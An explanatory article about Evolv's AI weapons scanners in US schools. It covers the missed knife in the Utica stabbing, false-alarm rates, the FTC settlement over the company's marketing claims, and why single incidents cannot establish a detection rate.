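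The school district of Utica, New York, bought Evolv scanners for 13 schools in 2022. On 31 October, a pupil stabbed another with a large knife at Proctor High School. BBC News' *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives* reports that the attacker had walked through a scanner, according to a source at the school who had seen the security video. Superintendent Brian Nolan said the district's investigation had found that the system "was not designed to detect knives". The district replaced the scanners at Proctor with metal detectors but couldn't afford to replace them everywhere. Staff at its other schools later found three more knives on pupils, each time because of a tip.

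Earlier that month, according to The Intercept, a law enforcement officer carrying his service revolver walked through a scanner twice at a parents' evening without setting it off. Evolv told the district to raise the sensitivity to the highest level, and the scanner then identified a seven-year-old's lunch box as a bomb.

The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, gives a different order of events. It says officials raised the sensitivity after the stabbing, which led to a false alarm rate of 50%. They may have raised it more than once, or not at every school. The order matters because, if the scanner at Proctor was already at its highest setting on 31 October, a simple adjustment couldn't have prevented the miss.

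A false alarm rate of 50% presumably means the scanner flagged half the people who walked through. In a school with 1,000 pupils, staff would have to search about 500 of them each morning. If the figure meant that half of all alarms were false, it would be a very good result. In Dorchester County, Maryland, internal records obtained by IPVM show 250 false alarms for every real hit. NBC Chicago reports that a school district in Rockford, Illinois, also had repeated false alarms from laptops, although its scanners detected five knives.

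### The case against Evolv

In November 2024 the FTC accused Evolv of deceiving customers by claiming that its scanner detected all weapons and ignored harmless items. The FTC alleged that the scanner failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average settings. In a passage quoted by the digital rights group EFF, it also called the company's distinction between a "weapons detection" system and a metal detector pure marketing. According to Ferguson, the FTC also alleged that Evolv had concealed its role in designing the NCS4 test and removing negative findings, as well as its sponsorship of lunches at NCS4 conferences.

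A judge approved Evolv's settlement with the FTC on 5 December 2024. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bans claims about weapons detection, false alarms or test results unless the company has reliable evidence for them. Qualified people must have gathered and evaluated that evidence objectively, using methods that their profession accepts. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations, so the case didn't establish how well the scanner works.

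The order also let some schools cancel their contracts, but not those that had tried the scanner for at least 30 days before buying, presumably because they could have discovered its limits in that time. But in a month's trial, a school mostly learns about false alarms. It learns very little about missed weapons unless it sends test weapons through the scanner.

### What one incident can prove

A single missed knife in Utica disproved the claim that the scanner detected all large knives, but it would have been consistent with a claim to detect 95% of them, which allows for 1 miss in 20.

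Records of an incident can also show which part of a system failed. In Baltimore County, the recorded times show that sending the principal an alert only after the reviewers had confirmed it would probably have prevented the police response. Without those times, the handcuffing would look like a failure of the software alone, and the obvious remedy would be better gun recognition, which is harder to achieve.

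A single incident cannot show how often a system fails, because that also depends on how many times it could have failed. Nobody knows how many knives passed through Utica's scanners, since a missed knife is usually discovered only if somebody uses or reports it.

Reports of successful detections, like police logs of correct alerts, don't include misses, so they can't be used to calculate a detection rate. Evolv told WCNC Charlotte that its scanners had detected 170,000 guns and knives in 2022. The scanners would have missed about 1,700 weapons if they detected 99% of those that passed through them, and about 123,000 if they detected 58%.

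Schools in Charlotte, North Carolina, found 31 guns in the 2021–22 school year and three in the part of the following year that WCNC Charlotte covered. Pupils may have stopped bringing guns because of the scanners, which would be a benefit even if the scanners missed some. Pupils may also have brought guns in without going through a scanner, as police found one gun that year on a pupil who hadn't gone through one.

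A school district could measure the miss rate itself by repeating what the officer in Utica did by accident. At each of 13 schools, an officer would carry a test weapon through the entrance once a week, with the scanner at its usual setting, after warning the principal and the local police. A 36-week school year would produce 468 walk-throughs, nearly 20 times as many as NCS4 made with large knives.
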